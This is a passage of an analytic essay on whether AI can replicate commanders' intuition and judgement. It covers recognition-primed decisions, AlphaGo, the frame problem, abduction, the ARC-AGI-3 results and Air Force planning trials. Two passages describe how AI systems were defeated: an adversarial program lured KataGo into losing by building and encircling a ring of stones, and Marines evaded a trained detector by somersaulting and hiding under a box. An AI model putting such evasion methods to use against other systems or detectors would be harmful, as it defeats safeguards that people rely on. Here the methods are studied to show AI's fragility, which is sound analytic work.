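Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832), called this ability *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, though he usually meant the mind's eye rather than the physical one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, quote his definition of it as "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long study. They add that he considered talent only part of it, and that officers develop the rest through education, experience and practice in deciding under uncertainty.

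The psychologist Gary Klein found a plausible mechanism while studying fire officers for the U.S. Army. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult incident, and the researchers picked out 156 points at which the officer could have chosen differently. At 127 (81%) of them, the officer recognised the situation as familiar and knew what to do. The officers compared options at 18 points and worked out something new at 11. They made 122 of the 156 decisions in less than a minute, and often did not feel that they had decided anything.

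Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. It has four steps:

1. The commander matches the scene to a familiar type, using cues such as the colour of the smoke, the aims of the moment and knowledge of how fires spread.
2. The match brings expectations about what will happen next, and a typical response, with one or two others in reserve.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response in this particular place.
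4. If it works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, or drops it and tries the next one.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign. The officer first thought of a standard rescue harness, imagined fitting it, and saw that turning her over to fit it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, could not find a simple way to adapt it, and settled on a ladder belt, all in under a minute. He never weighed two options against each other. But the belt was too big, and she slipped out of it into the arms of a crew below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked.

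The study therefore explains how experts decide quickly, but it provides little evidence of how well they decide, since the researchers did not grade the decisions. They also relied on officers' memories and did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that later studies found the same pattern in other fields, including military command.

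One incident in the original study suggests how officers decide when they lack relevant experience. A fire at an oil pumping station lasted a week, and the local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They recognised what to do at only 10 of its 22 decision points (45%), compared with 117 of 134 (87%) in all the other incidents. At the other 12 decision points in the oil fire, they compared options or invented them, often in groups and over several hours.

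### Guesses and gut feelings

Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A guess may be as fast and as hard to explain, but it is not based on a reliable cue.

An officer in the fire study led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the centre of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together in a house fire.

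He may well have been afraid too, but fear alone would not have been evidence about the floor, because people also feel it in safe buildings. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the U.S. Army War College draw a similar distinction in *Meat Versus Machines*, an essay in the college's online journal, War Room. They separate expert intuition from gut feelings inherited through evolution and from the belief that people have some spiritual access to truth. They argue that inherited feelings suit a world very different from modern war, and that nobody could test the belief in spiritual access.

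People cannot tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill. Kahneman found this out in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each one would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless as predictions, yet he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

### When to trust an intuition

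Kahneman spent his career documenting the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, so they expected to disagree about when to trust it. They agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues.

An environment can be regular even if its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they play well, but good play wins over time, so they can learn it. By contrast, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible. Some environments are even worse, because people learn false lessons from them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch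 that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and since he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

These conditions apply to tasks rather than to people. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which the two psychologists cite, listed photo interpreters among the experts who do well and intelligence analysts among those who do poorly. In the clinic case, an officer's sense that the vehicle looks like a launcher may deserve some trust if she has seen many launchers from the air and later learned which ones were real. Her sense of how the district will react to a strike probably deserves much less.

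Learning to read a sign reliably can take more practice than a career provides. Suppose that a sag in a canvas cover indicates a launcher 70% of the time. If an officer learns the truth about only ten vehicles with this sag, there is a 15% chance that the sign will be right in five cases or fewer, and she may well conclude that it is useless. After a hundred vehicles, the chance of being misled this way is almost zero. The same arithmetic applies to a neural network that has ten labelled examples of the sag.

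Feedback in war is also biased. If nobody inspects the wreck after a strike, a destroyed bread van may enter the records as a launcher. The officer grows more confident with each mistake, like the typhoid doctor, and a network trained on those records learns the same error. If the army spares a vehicle and it drives away, the army may never find out what it was.

Hill and Gerras argue that war seldom meets the conditions for expert intuition. Conditions change, feedback comes late or not at all, and bad decisions kill people who might have learned from them. They see a possible role for machines here, because software survives its errors and can retain the lessons. They also cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about twenty comparisons in 1954 and found simple statistical formulas more accurate than professional judgement in almost all of them. A large part of the reason seems to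 be that people weigh evidence inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg modelled how each of 29 clinicians weighed the scores on a personality test. On new cases, the models, which applied those weights the same way every time, were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

Formulas like Meehl's, however, need records of what actually happened and a stable relationship between cue and outcome. An army without reliable records of outcomes for its officers to learn from has none for its software either, so war limits the intuition of both. War Room counters that newer systems can learn a task from a few examples or none. This is true, but they do so by drawing on very large amounts of earlier training. That training helps them recognise a new model of lorry, but it helps much less against an enemy who has studied the system and behaves in a way that none of the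 training material contains.

### Does a trained network have intuition?

If intuition is only recognition, then a network that has learned to spot launchers has some intuition. It responds in a small fraction of a second, faster than any officer. It gives no reasons for its answers, but human experts cannot always explain theirs either. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Careful interviewing drew out a set of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature, and hospitals used them to train new nurses. Interviewing can therefore uncover some of the reasons behind an expert's intuition. How far the same is possible for networks is a question for interpretability research.

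Expert intuition and trained networks both depend on practice. A chess master may practise for 10,000 hours and learn between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Networks usually need far more practice than people do. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them.

Experts and trained networks differ most in situations outside the range of that practice. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and the officer above the burning basement had it. A basic classifier lacks this ability and scores an unfamiliar image like any other. Experts also miss the signs, and some fire officers have walked confidently into buildings that were about to collapse.

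A classifier also carries out only the first step of Klein's model. It has no equivalent of imagining a response and checking it for flaws, but some other AI systems have one.

### What happened in Go

Go players have long spoken of intuition, since the game has too many possible continuations for anyone to calculate. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program built at Google DeepMind. The team trained one network on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate, from the position alone, who would win. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to suggest promising moves, looked ahead from those moves, and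 used the second to help judge the resulting positions. Klein's fire officers similarly thought of an action through recognition and tested it by imagining how it would go, but they tried one idea at a time, whereas AlphaGo compared a great many lines of play.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that DeepMind's software gave a human about a one in 10,000 chance of playing, and commentators first thought it was a mistake. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally improbable, after which the program played badly.

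A successor, AlphaGo Zero, shows how much recognition alone contributed. It learned in 2017 entirely from games against itself. With look-ahead, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. When DeepMind switched the look-ahead off, so that the network played whichever move it ranked highest, the rating fell to 3,055. The full program would have beaten this version practically every time. But 3,055 was still close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten Fan Hui, so the network without look-ahead played about as well as a European champion who had time to think, if not better.

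Go satisfies both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions as well as any task could. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of them. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo, a freely available program that is stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late.

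Strong human players can anticipate this danger. One member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without computer help during play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won between 78% and 91% of games against the defended programs.

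Enormous practice in a perfectly regular environment was therefore not enough, because KataGo had learned mainly from opponents that played like itself and rarely built such rings. Military systems need practice against what a hostile and inventive opponent would choose to do. Armies have the same problem with officers, who train largely against colleagues from the same schools. But officers have different weaknesses, whereas every copy of a program has the same ones, and an enemy who captures or buys a copy can search for them at leisure.

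### Dogfights

Close-range air combat is another promising field for trained recognition. The physics is regular, a simulator can supply unlimited practice, and the winner is clear. DARPA tested this in its AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, was trained by reinforcement learning and had, by its developers' count, the equivalent of about twelve years' flying experience. It then beat an experienced air force F-16 pilot 5–0, also in a simulator.

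The contest differed from a pilot's real task in several ways that favoured software. The programs received exact data on the opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and could not be hurt. Heron's program also relied on head-on gun attacks that air force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision.

DARPA and the air force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Programs trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights up to September 2023. That month, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights, which is good evidence that such software can fly safely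 in a fight. The agencies did not disclose who won, so the flights are only weak evidence that it fights better than people.

Later work has turned to combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on radar and other sensors that the enemy tries to deceive. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI system called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights. It manoeuvred for a long-range shot and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire, and on the third flight it faced a real Gripen rather than a simulated one. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, also deals with long-range combat. Neither DARPA nor Saab and Helsing have published a score comparable with the 5–0 of 2020. Even a long run of victories would mostly show that a system can recognise positions and moves, whereas deciding whether to shoot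 at an unidentified aircraft also requires judgement.

### Is human intuition indispensable?

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and later military theorist, devised the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. People commonly use it to argue for speed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, regards this as a misreading, because Boyd gave most weight to orienting. Orienting means making sense of what one observes, and in Boyd's account a person's inheritance, culture, experience and present circumstances shape how they do it. Their orientation in turn influences what they notice, decide and do.

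Johnson uses this to argue that AI will make human commanders more important. War is unstable because the enemy reacts and small events can have large effects. Programs that learn from past data perform worse when the data are scarce or someone has tampered with the data. They also work without the political and cultural context that gives the data meaning. Johnson concedes that people have biases, but argues that their intuition, which rests on experience and memory, lets them make quick, workable decisions in new situations.

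Hill and Gerras consider the superiority of human intuition a "dangerous assumption", though they do not claim that machines are already better. They want researchers to treat human performance as a standard to beat. They fear that a country that assumes its officers are better will not build the systems that could test this, while its rivals do. They argue that objecting that a machine does not think as people do confuses means with ends, because what matters is whether it achieves the aim.

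On recognition, Hill and Gerras have the better case. Johnson says that AI systems lack an intuition that depends on experience and memory, but a network's weights are a product of its training experience, and he does not explain why that kind should count for less. Unpredictability does not support his case either, because it makes human forecasts fail too. People's orientation can also distort what they see. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter while fighting Iranian gunboats and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

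Johnson is more convincing about the wider meaning of orientation. A commander may know that the government wants a ceasefire by Friday, that an ally will leave the coalition after another civilian disaster, or that the aim of the campaign changed this morning. None of this is in the drone image. Software could receive such information, and a language model can read a briefing, which the narrow systems Johnson discussed in 2022 were much less able to do. But somebody must realise that the information matters to this strike. Calling that intuition uses the word loosely, and much of it is judgement as defined earlier.

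In Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop*, one contributor worries that automation is already merging observation and orientation into a single step of recognition, which is faster but removes the chance to reflect and correct. Klein's fire officers also merged the two steps, and did so successfully in familiar fires. They guarded against mistakes by comparing events with their expectations and changing their minds when the two differed. A military system that supplies a finished picture needs a similar check, made either by the software or by a person who still sees enough of the raw scene to notice something unexpected.

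Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, argue that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people, because human problems are too uncertain and open-ended. They propose combining human and machine intelligence, both by keeping people in the loop and by building models of human thinking, including intuitive reasoning, into machines.

### Does reliance wear intuition away?

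Keeping people in the loop preserves their intuition only if they keep using it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that AI changes the conditions in which officers form their judgement. An officer who repeatedly accepts the software's answer gets less practice in reaching her own, and if many headquarters use similar software, fewer people will see a situation differently. *From aye, aye to AI*, an Australian opinion piece in Defence Connect, warns that language models that reduce doctrine to a yes or no take away the work of thinking it through, which trains an officer and makes the resulting decision her own.

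This is plausible given Klein's findings, since recognition comes from practice. However, most of the evidence people cite for it concerns automation bias, which is how people act while a machine is advising them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat report that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these are wrong. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which users followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and were more likely to do so under a 30-second limit. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to find that people without the machine now do worse than they once did. No published study appears to have done this with military commanders.

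Researchers have studied this in other professions. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots' hands-on control was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If commanders are similar, their routine skills may survive while their situational awareness, the part closest to *coup d'oeil*, fades. However, the study compared pilots with the standard expected of them rather than with their own earlier performance.

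A medical study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), came closer to a before-and-after test. It covered four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain some of the drop, but a fall of this size within months is worrying.

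A school experiment may be more relevant to officers still in training. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave mathematics pupils in Turkey access to a language model. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

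Machines can also improve people's intuition. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Players made markedly better moves and tried more new ideas after programs overtook humans. Professionals study with the programs but play their matches alone, so each match exercises their own skill and ends in a clear result. Officers who approve a software-drafted plan get no comparable practice, and they may never learn whether their own plan would have been better.

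## Common sense and situations without precedent

An experienced officer who reads a software-drafted plan can often see at once that part of it won't work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in an American trial in the summer of 2025, planning software chose infrared-guided weapons without allowing for cloud, which blocks much infrared light. Common sense here means unstated background knowledge and a sense of what is relevant. An officer knows thousands of facts about weather, engines, roads and people, and she remembers the one about cloud when she is choosing a weapon. A commander relies most on both the knowledge and the sense of relevance when a situation has no close precedent.

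### The frame problem

Engineers who built symbolic AI had to write this background knowledge down, but collecting the facts was only part of the work. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a program that keeps a list of facts about the world and works out how each action would change it. Suppose the list for the clinic case records that the vehicle has launch tubes, that the clinic is open and that the drone is south of them. When the program calculates the effect of moving the drone north, one of its rules gives the drone's new position. But no rule states that the vehicle will still have its tubes afterwards or that the clinic will still be open, so the program can't deduce either.

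Programmers can add a rule for every fact that an action leaves alone. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 rules, almost all of them recording that nothing happens. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. The obvious repair is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule says otherwise, but researchers needed about two more decades to make logic draw only the sensible conclusions from that assumption. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs one rule of this form for each fact *F*:

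*F* holds after action *a* exactly when *a* makes *F* true, or *F* already held and *a* does not make it false.

With one more rule for each action, stating when it is possible, the total comes to about 1,100.

Reiter's method works if people have already listed everything that each action can change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described the remaining difficulty in 1984 with a story about robots. A robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and destroys the robot. Its designers build another that works out all the side effects of an action before it moves. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still proving that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then build a third that is meant to ignore irrelevant effects, but it sits outside the room, going through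 thousands of effects and marking each one as irrelevant.

A strike on the vehicle beside the clinic might cut the cable from a generator to the clinic's refrigerators and spoil the vaccines. A commander who knows about the cable can think of this without first considering things the strike would not affect, such as the price of bread in the capital. An expert system would take the vaccines into account only if somebody had written rules connecting strikes, cables and refrigerators.

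Large language models avoid much of this problem because they learn such connections from text, though they still miss some. Hand-programmed tools still have the problem. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the 2025 trial, explained its bad recommendations by saying that developers have to include all the right factors. They had only two weeks to do so, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

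### Outside the training data

Trained networks have a different weakness. They become unreliable on images unlike those they were trained on, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift.

In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported a case much like the one at the clinic. Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When they gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence was about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

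Suppose the commander's classifier had the same fault, so that only a quarter of the vehicles it scored at 0.9 were launchers. Striking would then be better than holding fire only if a mistaken strike were less than a third as bad as a successful one is good. If the true probability were 0.9, a mistaken strike could be up to nine times as bad.

More data could have fixed Simpson's program, since plenty of people have seen missiles from above, but it would not obviously help with an event that has never happened. Wilcox and Metcalf worry more about events with little or no precedent anywhere, such as an unexpected enemy tactic, a sudden political collapse or a new kind of technical failure. They call machine learning "fragile" because its performance depends on its data, and expect that it could fail catastrophically and unpredictably in such cases.

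### The argument from abduction

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference. In deduction, the conclusion follows from the premises. If all launchers of a certain model have six tubes and this is one of them, it has six tubes. Induction generalises from observed cases. If the last forty vehicles beside clinics were ambulances or delivery vans, the next one probably will be too. Abduction proposes a hypothesis to explain something surprising. If a vehicle that looks like a valuable launcher has stood unguarded for an hour, perhaps it is a decoy, because that would explain the lack of guards. The Duke of Wellington described the whole business of war as guessing what was on the other side of the hill, and abduction is a fair description of that kind of guess.

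Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, use the distinction to argue that predictions of AI in command are wrong at a fundamental level. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. War demands decisions based on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. The two forms of logic are not interchangeable.
4. Therefore more data or more computing power cannot make machine learning fit for command, whether tactical or strategic.

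If this is right, it applies to every machine-learning system anyone will ever build, so a fault in one program would matter much less.

Whether war demands abduction depends on the decision. Much staff work is routine, such as calculating fuel or scheduling tanker aircraft. Even in emergencies, Klein's fire officers usually recognised the situation and seldom had to work out something new. Hunter and Bowen could reply that nobody knows beforehand which day will be exceptional, and that a clever enemy will try to make the exceptions damaging. That seems right, and it is a good reason to have somebody watching who can notice when the work stops being routine, but it doesn't show that software cannot do the routine work. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that the historian Lawrence Freedman found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. But histories of command dwell on crises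 and quarrels and seldom cover ordinary supply runs, which may have plenty of pattern.

Hunter and Bowen also reject predictions that AI will assist with command decisions, but their argument supports this less well. A commander who reasons by abduction can still use the results of induction, just as a doctor can use a thermometer reading to form a hypothesis. They do seem to think AI can be useful to armies. The topics of their interview on the podcast Angry Planet included "the very real military uses of AI" as well as the claim that "targeting things is a command decision". So the dispute is partly about which tasks belong to command.

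The premise that machine learning relies on induction fits an image classifier, which learns from labelled examples and applies the result to new ones, but it fits some other systems badly. AlphaGo looked ahead by working out what positions would follow from a move under the rules of Go, which is deduction. AlphaGo Zero learned from examples it generated by playing itself. Wilcox and Metcalf answer that such simulations still depend largely on the data available, so a program that starts from bad data may learn the wrong lessons. This is a serious problem in war, because a combat simulator contains somebody's theory of how the enemy fights, whereas the rules of Go are known exactly. But people can improve a simulator with better information, so the problem does not support the argument from abduction, which was supposed to show that better information would not help.

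Computers have also performed a limited kind of abduction for decades. In 1973 the computer scientist Harry Pople published a paper on mechanising it, and later helped build INTERNIST-I, a program that proposed diseases to explain a patient's symptoms. Park and colleagues describe earlier work on expert systems for military situation assessment, which used one body of knowledge to identify the relevant hypotheses and another to evaluate them.

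An example with invented numbers shows how such a program could work in the clinic case. The program starts with probabilities of 0.6 for a launcher, 0.3 for a lorry carrying pipes and 0.1 for a decoy. The drone watches for an hour and sees neither guards nor crew, which would happen 5% of the time with a launcher, 50% of the time with a pipe lorry and 60% of the time with a decoy. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance gives 0.03, 0.15 and 0.06. Dividing these by their sum, 0.24, gives new probabilities of 0.125 for the launcher, 0.625 for the pipe lorry and 0.25 for the decoy, so the pipe lorry is now the most probable explanation.

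But suppose the vehicle is a drilling rig that has come to sink a well for the clinic. The program does not have that hypothesis and will never form it, however much footage the drone collects. Hunter and Bowen's argument depends on abduction in this fuller sense, which includes coming up with the drilling rig as a possible explanation.

Induction is logically different from forming a hypothesis, since no list of past vehicles implies a hypothesis about a new kind. But a system that learned by induction may still be able to form hypotheses. Natural selection only preserved what had worked in the past, and it produced people who form them. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, yet if somebody describes the scene and asks what else the vehicle could be, a current model may well suggest a drilling rig. Its training text mentioned drilling rigs, but the officer has heard of them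 too. It is harder to say whether a model can come up with a useful hypothesis that nobody has ever written down, and only experiments can answer that.

Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle for AI. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a 2019 proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues that no program can work out the winner of the card game Magic: The Gathering from every possible position, even when the players have no choices left to make. War is surely no simpler than Magic. However, the proof rules out only a procedure that is always right, and people play Magic well without one. No one knows of a way for human commanders to escape the same limit, either.

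People's abductive inferences also go wrong, sometimes disastrously. In early October 1973 Israeli intelligence officers saw Egyptian forces building up along the Suez Canal and explained it as an exercise. They believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. Their hypothesis accounted for most of what they saw, but Egypt attacked on 6 October. An army deciding whether to use a machine should compare it with staffs like this one, because no perfect reasoner is available.

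### The Taiwan exercise

Wilcox and Metcalf offer a classroom exercise as evidence that AI cannot perform abduction. On 1 July 2025, students on the U.S. Army's basic course for strategists used Donovan, a Scale AI system running on GPT-4o, to help them propose American policy after a cyber-attack by China. The students settled on a proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator then remarked that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it stopped being a popular topic in the news. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan had mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could only return language predicted from earlier observations, that bringing up Taiwan required abduction, and that no amount of prompting would have produced the insight.

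The exercise supports much less than this. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and describe no control group, so the exercise cannot show whether students without Donovan, or with a different model, would have thought of Taiwan. The students did not think of it either, though nobody doubts that they are capable of abduction.

Taiwan was also a poor example of an unprecedented situation. It is one of the most discussed subjects in US-China relations, and GPT-4o's training text must have contained a great deal about it. The students and the software both had the background knowledge but failed to see that it was relevant, which is a failure of common sense. A standing instruction to list regional flashpoints might have corrected this. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report asking Donovan an open question of that kind, though this would have been an easy way to test their claim about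 prompting.

### Games without instructions

A fairer test of abduction would use tasks that neither people nor machines have met before. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that tries to do this with small interactive games, designed to test whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns". The games come with no instructions, so a player has to find out by trial both how things work and what the goal is. They assume only core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people, who can solve every game. In March 2026 the leading models still struggled with the benchmark.

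By September this had changed. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one lets the model carry forward notes it selects. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the same harness. Astra also scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves its hidden working between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different tests. Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, so remembering earlier work seems to matter a great deal in these games.

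ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned its observations into compact logical rules about how each game worked, and invented its own shorthand to track them. Guessing the hidden rules of a game from a few surprising results is close to what Peirce meant by abduction, and Astra is a product of machine learning. So the claim that more data and computing power cannot help with abduction looks wrong, at least for this kind of hypothesis.

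A defender of the argument could say the games resemble others in Astra's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable as training data came to target them. The scores above come from games that ARC Prize keeps private, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Researchers also know little about how people do the same task. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) has begun to collect recordings of players thinking aloud as they explore the games, which could show whether people and models form hypotheses in similar ways.

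An unfamiliar puzzle is still very different from an enemy. The rules of a game stay the same while the player learns them, and nothing on the screen is there to mislead. A player can try a move to see what happens, but a commander can't strike the vehicle beside the clinic as an experiment, and even a low pass by the drone may warn the crew. An enemy who realises that his opponent understands his methods will change them, and he may set out decoys so that the most natural explanation is wrong. Each game also has a definite goal and confirms when the player has reached it, whereas people have to choose the aims of a campaign and may disagree about whether they have achieved them.

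Paul Scharre gives an example of deliberate surprise in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a robot's detection software on a group of U.S. Marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight. The Marines succeeded because they looked for behaviour that the training had left out. A newer system might well flag a moving box, but they could use the same approach against it.

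### Trials of machine-made plans

Few public trials have compared plans drafted by software with plans drafted by people. Park and colleagues attribute the shortage of evidence to military secrecy. In one early experiment, *COA-GPT* (2024), Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the U.S. Army's research laboratory had language models plan a battle in the video game StarCraft II. The plans took seconds to produce and generally scored better than those of programs trained by reinforcement learning, but led to more friendly casualties. The scores came from the game, so a plan's rating depended on how heavily the game weighted those casualties.

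The U.S. Air Force has published figures from a longer series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Teams of programmers, most of them from private companies, get about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle staff's work. In the first DASH, in 2025, a staff of Americans and Canadians worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial finding that, with AI, the staff made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, while the software made errors about as often as people did. However, the staff had already practiced once before they got the AI, which may explain some of the improvement.

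The second DASH, in July 2025, was the one with the cloud problem, and its task was to match weapons to targets. Claude said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the software produced 400 times as many options per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the trials, reported a sixteen-fold gain in speed in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two officers may have been timing different parts of the work.

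Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The department rated the software about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%.

Having many options helps only if somebody can sort them. Six thousand solutions for 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, 90 of the 300 won't work, and no staff has time to find them all. The software ranked its options, so it matters more how often the top few were valid, but the published percentages don't include that. Claude described the errors as subtle rather than blatant, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch. In a War College game the same month, users anchored on a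 flawed plan from Donovan before they noticed what was wrong with it.

In the third DASH, in September 2025, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to draft whole courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%.

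Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force itself judged the plans. Neither account gives the number of plans judged or indicates whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people's options in general. The company behind the best tool had tidied the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form its software could process.

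The people were at a disadvantage in other ways. Most of them had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, ships and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants used unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had to read about 20 pages of new material under deliberate time pressure. Organisers simulated the effects of weather by hand, so the trial did little to test whether software would now account for clouds.

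The software did better than people here, although Wilcox and Metcalf would expect unfamiliar problems to favour people. The tasks included investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting ship. But the information needed to solve them was mostly in the briefing, and Ohlund explained that people forgot or misremembered it while the best tools retained everything. The result is good evidence that software can plan with a large body of new facts. It is much weaker evidence of what software would do if the briefing had left out the most important fact, or if an enemy had planted a false one.

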